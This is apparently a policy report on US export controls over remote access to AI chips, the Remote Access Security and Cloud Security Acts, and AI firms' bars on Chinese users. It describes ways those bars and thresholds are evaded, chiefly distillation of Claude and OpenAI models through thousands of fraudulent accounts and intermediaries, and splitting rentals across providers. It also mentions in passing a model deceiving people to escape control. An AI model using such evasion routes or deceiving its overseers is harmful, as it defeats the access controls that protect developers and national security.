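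BIS's use of the word "access" also creates a difficulty for shared networks that allot chips on demand. A customer that normally uses 200 chips may be able to call on 2,000. If BIS counts all the computing power the customer could use, the operator may need a licence for an account that rarely comes near the threshold. The operator could set a firm cap on the account or, as Morrison Foerster suggests considering, keep computing power for customers from Group D:5 and Macau separate.

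Combining sites is less effective against a customer that uses several operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, 7,000 in total, and none of the providers would need a licence unless their data centres were linked. Pre-training one large model this way would be hard, because chips in different places would have to exchange large amounts of data over slow connections. But the company could easily divide the work of running a model for users or generating synthetic data. It could also divide much of the computing in reinforcement learning, in which many copies of a model attempt tasks independently. The Diffusion Rule's ban on training a restricted model even "in part" was aimed at such splitting, but the November rule has no equivalent.

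### The exemption for recommender systems

An operator does not need a licence under § 744.24 for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for social network users or products for shoppers. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

ByteDance and Alibaba both have large businesses of this kind outside China. If ByteDance uses the 2,304 B200s it rents from Nscale in Norway to recommend TikTok videos, Nscale can keep renting them out without a licence. But if ByteDance uses them to train a language model, Nscale needs a licence, because the cluster has a TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. ByteDance has not disclosed how it uses the chips.

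An operator can apply the threshold by counting its customer's chips, but to apply the exemption it must also know what the customer uses them for. The customer can switch from recommending videos to training a chatbot without changing the hardware. Modern recommender systems are large neural networks, so training one may look similar from outside to training a language model.

The operator could ask the customer to state in writing how it uses the chips, then compare that statement with the customer's network traffic. The comparison would be less reliable if the customer also trained its recommender on the same cluster, or split the chips evenly between exempt and other work.

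Even so, exempting recommenders spares BIS from reviewing applications for a large amount of ordinary consumer business. It also gives Chinese companies with shops and apps abroad a weaker case that the rule is aimed at commerce instead of security.

### Why chips in the United States probably escape

Section 744.24 requires a licence for the export, reexport or in-country transfer of chips. It does not prohibit anyone from supplying computing power, and it does not cover the use of chips inside the United States. BIS's explanation is less clear about location. One part refers to "overseas data centers", but another refers to data centres "wherever located", which could suggest that the rule covers Virginia as well as Malaysia.

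Suppose an American provider buys 10,000 B200s for a data centre in Virginia and rents all of them to ByteDance. If a factory in Texas built the servers, they never leave the country, so there is no export. If a factory in Taiwan built them, shipping them to Virginia is not a reexport, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. The lease to ByteDance changes how the chips are used, but it is not an in-country transfer, because that has to take place within a foreign country. On this reading, "wherever located" means that the licence requirement applies to exported chips in any country, but not to domestic chips.

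BIS's separate power over services that Americans provide does not fill the gap, because it does not cover ordinary cloud computing for a Chinese technology company.

The law firm Wiley concluded that the rule "materially narrows" the exception but does not, on its face, entirely overturn BIS's earlier position on cloud services. The 2009 opinion that supplying computing power is not an export therefore still seems to protect a provider in Virginia.

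Domestic data centres might affect the calculation indirectly. If an American provider links a site in Malaysia with a much larger one in Virginia, and Tencent can use both, BIS could add the two together when deciding whether the Malaysian chips need a licence. The provider could avoid this by keeping the sites separate or by serving Tencent only from Virginia.

This leaves Chinese customers with a reason to move their work to data centres in the United States. In some respects Washington would prefer that to their using data centres in Malaysia, since US authorities can search an American data centre or order its operator to hand over records. But nobody has to notify BIS of the rental, because the 2024 proposal to require reports on foreign customers never took effect. And once the customer has trained a model, it can send the weights home, because BIS has abolished the only control on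 exporting them. Extending the licence requirement to domestic rentals would probably take a new statute or a return to the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Chips already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect come under a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

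The 90-day demand is on weaker legal ground than the rest of § 744.24. If Nscale keeps renting the same chips to ByteDance for the same purpose as in 2025, nobody ships anything and neither the user nor the use changes, so it is hard to identify an export, reexport or transfer that would require a licence. Unusually, BIS also threatens the future chip supply of operators that ignore the deadline, rather than threatening a penalty for breaking the rules. That may be enough to make a company comply if it depends on new American chips every year.

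BIS avoids this difficulty if the original deals already needed licences, and its explanation of the rule suggests that they did. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. One could argue that a chip sold to a Malaysian operator is "for" Tencent if the operator bought it to fill a Tencent contract. On that argument, some of the largest deals of the past three years may have been unlawful from the start.

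Morrison Foerster calls the statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about earlier deployments significant but contestable, and companies have good grounds for contesting them. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 had led the industry to believe that rentals were outside the EAR. In 2023, BIS asked what rules it might need for customers who rented computing power, which it would have had little reason to ask if the existing rules already covered them. And in guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS assured "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. The assurance also covered storing, servicing and disposing of the chips, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

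An operator can rely on the reassurance only if its other activities were lawful, which is the point in dispute. The dispute could be expensive for operators, since the government can bring a case under ECRA up to five years after a violation. An operator that applies for a licence by February will also have to tell BIS about a rental that BIS may think was illegal.

### Licences for five countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

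The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use the chips. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption gives American cloud providers a considerable advantage over local ones. Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one even if all its customers are Malaysian. But Oracle still needs a licence under § 744.24 if it knows the chips will serve Tencent above the threshold.

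The two requirements apply differently to the deals reported in 2026. The table assumes the chip numbers given in those reports.

| Deal | Size compared with the threshold | Licence to serve the Chinese customer | Licence to bring in more chips because of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Nscale, Norway | 7 times | Needed by 17 February 2027, unless the chips run a recommender system | Not needed |
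| Tencent and Oracle, Southeast Asia | At least 40 times in total, even if every chip is an A100 | Needed wherever a site or linked group exceeds the threshold | Not needed, but the exporter must report shipments to the listed countries |
| Tencent and Nscale, Indonesia (planned) | 30 times | Needed before the chips ship | Needed |
| Alibaba and Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | 24 times for the H200 contract alone | Needed if Megaspeed delivered the machines | Needed, and Megaspeed is also on the Entity List |

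BIS has two chances to intervene in the planned Indonesian deal before any chips arrive. In Norway the chips are already in place, and BIS depends on Nscale to come forward.

BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories and packaging companies, which must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that now faces a licence requirement. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to obtain new AI chips through a design firm in, say, Singapore.

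Finally, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which was still legally in effect although BIS had not enforced it. This removed the worldwide licence requirement and several licence exceptions, and restored the earlier list of restricted destinations. It also abolished 4E091, the classification for the weights of advanced closed models. A Chinese company that trains a model abroad, whether below the threshold or under a licence, can now send the weights to China without a separate licence, unless BIS required one as a condition of the rental or another control applies.

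According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two elements of the Diffusion Rule: a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Without that reach, § 744.24 might not cover many chips that go from Taiwan to a data centre abroad and never pass through the United States.

### Whether BIS can enforce it

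BIS depends heavily on chip sellers and data-centre operators to find out who the customers are, and its own inquiries can be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, ABC News reports, but in November 2026 US officials were still trying to establish who really owned the company. A smaller operator would probably attract less attention.

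To check compliance with § 744.24, an inspector needs contracts, payment records and access logs as well as a count of the chips. Those documents belong to companies in Malaysia or Norway, and to get them BIS would normally need the company or its government to cooperate.

Large rentals leave traces elsewhere, such as Nscale's stock-market filing and the deposits that Alibaba's subsidiary paid to Megaspeed. A bank or chip seller that saw such a payment would have good reason to ask about it. But a supplier's checks can stop only its own sales, and Megaspeed turned to another seller after Nvidia cut it off.

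BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction for a violation, and wilful violations are crimes. The civil penalties may be hard to collect from a foreign company with no assets in the United States, but BIS can put a company on the Entity List without its cooperation.

BIS extended its threats to governments. It says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. The department could also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The import restrictions would affect industries that have nothing to do with AI, so a government with a large export trade would have to take the threat seriously. But they would also raise costs for US importers.

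The rule's first test will come in February 2027, when the 90 days run out. If many operators apply for licences, BIS will know more than it ever has about Chinese use of American chips abroad. A small number of applications would be hard to interpret, because operators might have ended their Chinese contracts, reduced them to just below the threshold, claimed the recommender exemption or ignored the deadline.

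### Who wrote the rule

When it announced the rule, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written it. Agencies often consult one another on export rules but do not usually attribute the text to someone else. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan.

The statement came during a public dispute between the Treasury and Commerce Departments. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. On the day BIS issued the rule, President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

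Work on a remote-access rule began before the Megaspeed scandal peaked. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a reduced version of the Diffusion Rule that officials might share with industry as early as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later cited two people familiar with the process and noted that the rule could help the department push back against criticism. The scandal did not produce the idea for the rule, though it probably affected the timing and perhaps the text.

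BIS will have to decide whether the threshold applies to each customer, what counts as a recommender system and which rentals deserve a licence. If officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council chose the rule's wording, BIS may need their agreement before explaining or changing it. Officials will decide each licence application case by case, and the departments have already disagreed in public about how strict to be with China.

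### Reactions from industry, Singapore and China

Lawyers advising the industry told data-centre operators to start checking their customers and contracts immediately. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that companies had generally expected some of the changes but not others, and that the unexpected ones would have major implications for many industries. It suggested companies raise their concerns with the agency through trade associations as well as in formal comments.

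Singapore was reviewing the new controls by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). It had already confirmed its own investigation of Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. In Singapore and the other four countries, the rule puts locally owned data centres at a direct disadvantage, because they must wait for licences that their American competitors do not need. The five governments could try to win better treatment by policing diversion themselves, but BIS has given them little certainty that this would work, since it set no end date for the licence requirement.

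China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the same day if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS had issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping for the third time that year, during what ABC News called a fragile trade truce. The rule took effect on 19 November as planned.

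## The Remote Access Security Act and the Cloud Security Act

The November 2026 rule restricts rentals indirectly, by requiring licences for the chips behind them. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in various forms since 2024, would let BIS regulate rentals directly. The House of Representatives passed one version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has its own narrower version but has passed neither. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that a customer linked to a foreign adversary is misusing their services.

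Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their only chance of passing before then is probably as part of the annual defence bill.

### What BIS can regulate today

ECRA lets the government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. It also lets the government control what Americans do anywhere in the world, but only in connection with a short list of subjects, from nuclear explosives and missiles to foreign military, security and intelligence services. That list does not cover renting chips to a company that wants to train a shopping assistant, so BIS can regulate the rental only if it involves an export or transfer of the chips.

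In November BIS treated a new use of the chips as an in-country transfer. ECRA's wording gives this argument some support, since a change of end use or end user is enough for a transfer. But the argument applies only when one of these changes, and it does not work for chips in the United States. A court would also have to accept that the cloud customer, who never possesses the chip, is its end user or gives it a new end use.

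The bill's sponsors took a narrower view of BIS's powers. In his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that bad actors could train AI models on advanced chips and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". That was slightly too sweeping even before the November rule. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that remote access to controlled technology can already count as an export, and Americans may need a licence to support certain activities. But for ordinary commercial rentals, McCormick's description matched how BIS had read the law since 2009.

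### A new power, and no new ban

Both versions of the bill would add remote access to what ECRA lets the government control. They insert the phrase throughout the statute so that BIS could license remote access, investigate it and punish violations. For example, ECRA already lets BIS ban a violator from exporting controlled items, and either version would also let BIS ban the violator from using them over a network.

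The House version, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

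According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS generally interprets US jurisdiction as covering everything subject to the EAR. That includes anything in the United States, so it covers both an Nvidia chip in Virginia and one in Malaysia.

ByteDance's rental of 2,304 B200s in Norway would meet all these conditions except the last, which requires a determination by the Secretary. Even after that determination, ByteDance could keep using the chips until BIS issued a regulation. The bill leaves BIS to decide which items, users and uses would need a licence and how to judge applications, so the rules could cover every advanced AI chip, only a few military customers, or nothing.

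The bill does not require a regulation or set a deadline for one. The Secretary only has to keep two congressional committees informed of any rules the department is planning, and BIS does not need their approval. Some of the bill's supporters described it as doing more, including Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, who said during the House debate that it "demands that the administration act".

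The House definition is also odd because it covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", language that lawyers normally use for someone accused of wrongdoing. Here it describes the access, so it seems to concern the customer's state of mind. Congress may have meant the provider's, so that a cloud company could be liable for carelessly failing to check who its customers were. BIS would probably have to settle this in its regulation. The bill does say that the definition does not weaken what prosecutors must prove about a defendant's state of mind in a criminal case.

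### Two versions that differ on almost every point

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 that month, and the full House passed it on 12 January 2026. McCormick and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had introduced a Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025.

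The text before the U.S. Congress in 2024 covered remote access by any foreign person, but only to items on the Commerce Control List. Lawler's version removed that limit. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) kept it and added several other limits.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
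| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | Permanent | Ten years |

The Senate version uses a form of the headquarters test, so it covers a Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China. It also covers companies located in one of the four countries, which would include a German carmaker's office in Shanghai. But it leaves out most of Country Group D:5, including Belarus and Venezuela, whose companies the November rule covers. The House version would let BIS choose any country and change the list as companies moved. BIS could then cover a start-up that had relocated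 from Beijing to Singapore, but a future administration could also restrict customers in Germany or Japan.

Neither version deals well with a Chinese company's US subsidiary. ECRA does not count a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, so the House definition would probably not cover the subsidiary. The Senate definition covers it because of its parent, but only if the access comes from abroad. Engineers in a ByteDance office in California could therefore rent chips located in Virginia, as long as no one at the company used them from abroad.

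The difference between "could pose" and "has demonstrated" may matter more than any other. Under the House text, the Secretary could act on a forecast. Under the Senate text, the Secretary would need evidence from something that had already happened. The Senate's sponsors gave three examples of serious risks:

- training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to obtain, automates hacking against a wide range of targets or deceives people in order to escape their control;
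- using tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations;
- carrying out surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights.

These are only examples, so the Secretary could rely on others. It is less clear what would count as a demonstration. The more natural reading is that past use of the same kind of chip is enough, so the Secretary could point to what existing models can do. If the Secretary instead had to show that a particular customer had already built a dangerous model, the power would come too late to prevent it.

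The Senate version would also require a public report within a year on topics including privacy, compliance costs and licensing speed. Before issuing any rules, the Secretary would have to tell Congress how they would likely affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that its bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from the four countries, and he gave the Senate's three examples. The House text contains neither that restriction nor the examples, so some members may have voted for a considerably broader power than they realised.

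### Which cloud services the law should cover

NIST, the US standards agency, defines two kinds of cloud service besides IaaS. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the machines and basic software, while the customer supplies its own programs and data. Software as a service (SaaS) gives the customer a finished program, such as an online word processor or a chatbot.

The Senate version covers only IaaS. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this is too narrow. To train a model in Malaysia, Alibaba could rent servers and install its own software, which would be IaaS. It could also upload its data and training program to a managed service, and the provider would assign the chips, run the job and return the finished model. Alibaba would get the same weights either way, but BIS might have no power over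 the second arrangement. IAPS recommends adding PaaS to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

There are reasons to keep the definition narrow. IAPS itself warns that a law written too broadly could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". Latham & Watkins credits BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud software with helping the SaaS industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every customer interaction as a possible export. The trade lawyer Scott Wise expects even a law aimed at chips to disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has assumed that supplying computing power is not an export. The largest known deals, such as Tencent's lease from Oracle, also look like IaaS, so the narrow definition would probably cover most of the computing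 power at issue.

IAPS has the stronger argument on training. If Congress restricted only IaaS, a provider could avoid the restriction by putting a layer of management software between the customer and the chips. IAPS would also keep the Senate's limits on countries and items, which reduces the risk to ordinary software.

### Whether BIS could control access to AI models

Under the House version, BIS could probably require a licence before an American company let foreign users query its AI model. *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, gives SaaS as an example of what the bill would let BIS regulate, and IAPS reads the bill the same way.

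BIS could argue that a customer who sends a question to a model is remotely using the model itself, which is software running on a server. It could also argue that the customer is remotely using the chips that run the model, even without choosing or controlling them. The second argument would be useful because it does not depend on how BIS classifies the model. Under either argument, BIS would have a power that it disclaimed in 2014, when it concluded that a foreign customer could use a program on a server without causing an export of software.

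The Senate version would not give BIS this power. An IaaS customer can run software of its choosing, which a chatbot user cannot do. IAPS's proposed change would make this boundary less clear. Services that let customers fine-tune a company's model would be regulated. The word "operate" might also cover services that let customers pick a model from a catalogue and run it on the provider's machines, and these services are hard to distinguish from ordinary model APIs.

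The amended Senate text covers only items on the Commerce Control List. BIS removed the weights of advanced closed models from that list in November, when it abolished classification 4E091. To regulate access to a model under the Senate text, BIS would have to list such models again or rely on controls on the chips that run them.

IAPS does not think Congress should necessarily leave SaaS out. The Commerce Department has already used a letter based on the military-intelligence rules to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and it is unclear whether that letter lawfully covered people who only used the models remotely. IAPS suggests Congress could instead define what BIS may and may not do, so that officials would have less need to stretch other powers. The House text lacks that clarity because its sponsors spoke almost entirely about chips and set no specific limits for models.

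### What the Act would add to the November rule

If BIS had power over the service itself, it would no longer have to find a transfer of chips in order to regulate a rental. It could require licences for rentals from data centres in the United States, which the November rule probably does not cover. It could also regulate rentals that began years ago and have not changed since. BIS is demanding that operators obtain licences for these by February 2027, but that demand has a weak legal basis.

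BIS could also apply the Entity List to rentals. Citing the Financial Times, supporters of the bill wrote to the Senate in February 2026 that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, had used restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers. Under the November rule, an operator can still rent up to 12,000,000 TPP to a company on the list without a licence. With the new power, BIS could lower that limit to zero for listed companies.

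The Act's clear reference to remote access would make BIS's rules on it easier to defend in court. ECRA blocks most of the usual challenges to an export rule, but a company facing prosecution could still argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

If the bill fails, companies may quote its sponsors against the November rule, since McCormick said that BIS had no power to require a licence. That argument would probably not succeed on its own, because American courts give little weight to what later legislators say about an earlier law. BIS's own opinions are better evidence for the companies.

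If passed, the Senate version could give companies a new argument against BIS's November rule, because it would allow BIS to control remote access only for four countries, only after a demonstrated risk and only for ten years. A company from Belarus could argue that Congress had now set the limits of BIS's power over cloud computing, and that the rule exceeded them. BIS could answer that its rule controls transfers of chips, under a part of ECRA that the new law did not change. Neither version includes a clause preserving BIS's existing powers over rentals, although Congress could easily add one.

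### The Cloud Security Act

The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, announced the bill on 26 June 2026. It became H.R. 9546 four days later, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026).

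Providers need permission because American privacy law generally bars them from giving customers' content or records to the government. The main statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, allows exceptions, such as in emergencies or when the customer consents. A suspicion that a customer is secretly working for a Chinese company does not clearly fit any of them. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) argued that this creates a legal risk for any company that wants to report suspicious behaviour.

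The government can already subpoena some customer records, but it has to know which provider to ask and which customer to ask about. A voluntary report could identify both, which might speed up slow inquiries like the one into Megaspeed.

The bill's sponsors have described it inconsistently. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities, but the rest of the statement describes giving providers the tools to report misuse. The official title recorded by the U.S. House of Representatives refers only to "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government relating to specified foreign entities". That wording fits a bill that permits reporting much better than one that requires identity checks, which BIS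 proposed in 2024.

A voluntary system has a weakness, because a provider that reports a large customer may lose it. A provider earning hundreds of millions of dollars from a single lease has a strong reason to give that customer the benefit of the doubt. Companies are most likely to report small accounts that appear to belong to hackers, or customers that would embarrass the company if someone else discovered them.

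The Cloud Security Act would also do little about foreign operators such as Nscale and Megaspeed, because American privacy law is not the main thing stopping them from telling BIS about their customers. It is unclear what American providers would report as misuse, since most rentals to Chinese companies from data centres in the United States are still legal. The bill would therefore be more useful if Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS used it to restrict those rentals.

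### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act include Republican and Democratic critics of China, conservative think-tank scholars and AI safety campaign groups. Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, co-led the bill with Lawler in the House, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued in the January debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

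The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised the February letter to the Senate, with signatories from the Council on Foreign Relations, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. The signatories cited a Barron's report that Tencent had gained access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. If those were B200s, the deal was about 45 times the threshold BIS later set. The signatories also argued that little separates commercial from military AI in China, citing Georgetown University research that found nearly three-quarters of the suppliers in the Chinese military's AI contracts were civilian companies without state ownership.

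IAPS estimates that renting would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%, if reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s are right. That implies China has access to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources. Comparing the power needs of a few known deals with those of all Chinese data centres gives a figure of 2%. The IAPS estimate is far higher mainly because it counts only advanced AI computing and includes many more rentals.

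In June 2026 a larger group asked congressional leaders to put the Act in the defence bill, along with four other measures. Its letter, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), called for a ban on remote access by companies affiliated with China and for compulsory know-your-customer checks. Neither version of the Act includes the ban or the checks. BIS could introduce the ban by regulation and make the checks a condition of a licence, but Congress would be leaving both decisions to the administration.

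Every speaker in the floor debate supported the bill, and the 22 representatives who voted against it did not explain their votes there. The House considered the bill under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill got 94% of the votes cast. More detailed reservations have come from lawyers and researchers, who mostly accept the bill's aim but worry about how much power the House text would give BIS.

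### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act went to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025 and appears to have remained there. Since the full Senate has little time left to debate it separately, supporters have looked to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, as a way to pass it. In July, Freshfields named the NDAA as a possible route and gave the Act a "meaningful chance" of becoming law.

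The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, other export-control bills have made more progress. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that senators planned to add three to their version:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write limits on chip sales to adversaries into law;
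- the Chip Security Act, which would require technology to verify where exported chips are;
- the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Chinese embassy objected to the plan, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), an August coalition letter from the Foundation for American Innovation, named the same three bills but did not mention the Remote Access Security Act. None of the three would give BIS power over rentals.

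The Nvidia scandal then increased support for chip controls. Senator Tom Cotton, a cosponsor of the Senate version, said he had long warned the administration about China getting advanced chips through both smuggling and remote access, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. On 3 December the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed a set of bills for the defence package for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's description of them as restrictions on "the sale of advanced chips to China". That description fits the AI OVERWATCH Act better than a bill about renting them, so Scott's endorsement is weak evidence that the Remote Access Security Act is in the package. There is no public sign that the Cloud Security Act is in it either.

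According to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November and expected to release the final text in December. They could still add either measure. Carter (2026) reported in *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* that the Banking Committee has subpoenaed the Commerce Secretary, who has agreed to testify in public on 17 December. Senators could ask him at the hearing whether the department thinks it needs the new power now that it has issued a rule.

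If Congress leaves both bills out, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, and the House will have to vote again on the Remote Access Security Act, as it did after the 2024 version lapsed. The new Congress may be receptive. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, expects Democrat Elizabeth Warren to lead the committee. He told Politico that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and several Republicans would pursue the issue even if President Trump pressed his party to drop it.

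## How AI companies bar users in China, and how the bars are evaded

Congress and BIS have concentrated on rented chips, while most limits on who may query an American AI model have come from the companies that own the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, refuse to serve users in China. According to both companies and three US government agencies, Chinese laboratories have used the two companies' models anyway and trained their own on the answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much this improved the Chinese models.

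### From a list of countries to a test of ownership

On 24 June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers that it would begin blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Shi (2024), in *US' OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*, reported that the block covered mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. None of them was among the 188 countries and regions OpenAI then supported. OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* reported that developers there had been reaching OpenAI's models through intermediaries. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the block as enforcement of an existing policy, and OpenAI's spokeswoman explained it by saying that the company did not "support access" from those regions. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, which sell competing models, posted notices encouraging the affected developers to switch.

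Google has also left mainland China and Hong Kong off the list of places where developers can use its Gemini models through an API. But cloud companies resell many of the same models and sign up their own customers. When OpenAI imposed its block, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could keep using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, from data centres outside mainland China.

A rule based on location lets in a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region such as China, wherever it operates. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic's stated reason, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), is that governments like China's can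 legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic was also concerned that subsidiaries could use Claude to improve their parents' own models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move by a major American AI company to bar customers because of foreign ownership, and estimated that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

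Anthropic's test works much like the headquarters test for chips. It barred ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, from having a Claude account, although Spring could rent B200 chips in Norway for another fourteen months without anyone needing a licence. A start-up that moves its parent company out of China might pass either test.

A company must know who its customers are to apply an ownership test. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people setting up false accounts exploited most often. By September it could also demand proof of identity from accounts that showed signs of reselling Claude or operating from China, Russia or Iran, and it banned those that failed. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers would have required a check before each foreign customer opened an account.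 Waiting for suspicious behaviour spares most customers from having to prove their identity, but it lets people use false accounts until they arouse suspicion.

### The campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic reported

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and said it had detected new methods of getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026, based on a Bloomberg report). In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the committee that Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

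Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and the model's answer. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on Claude's strongest areas, such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

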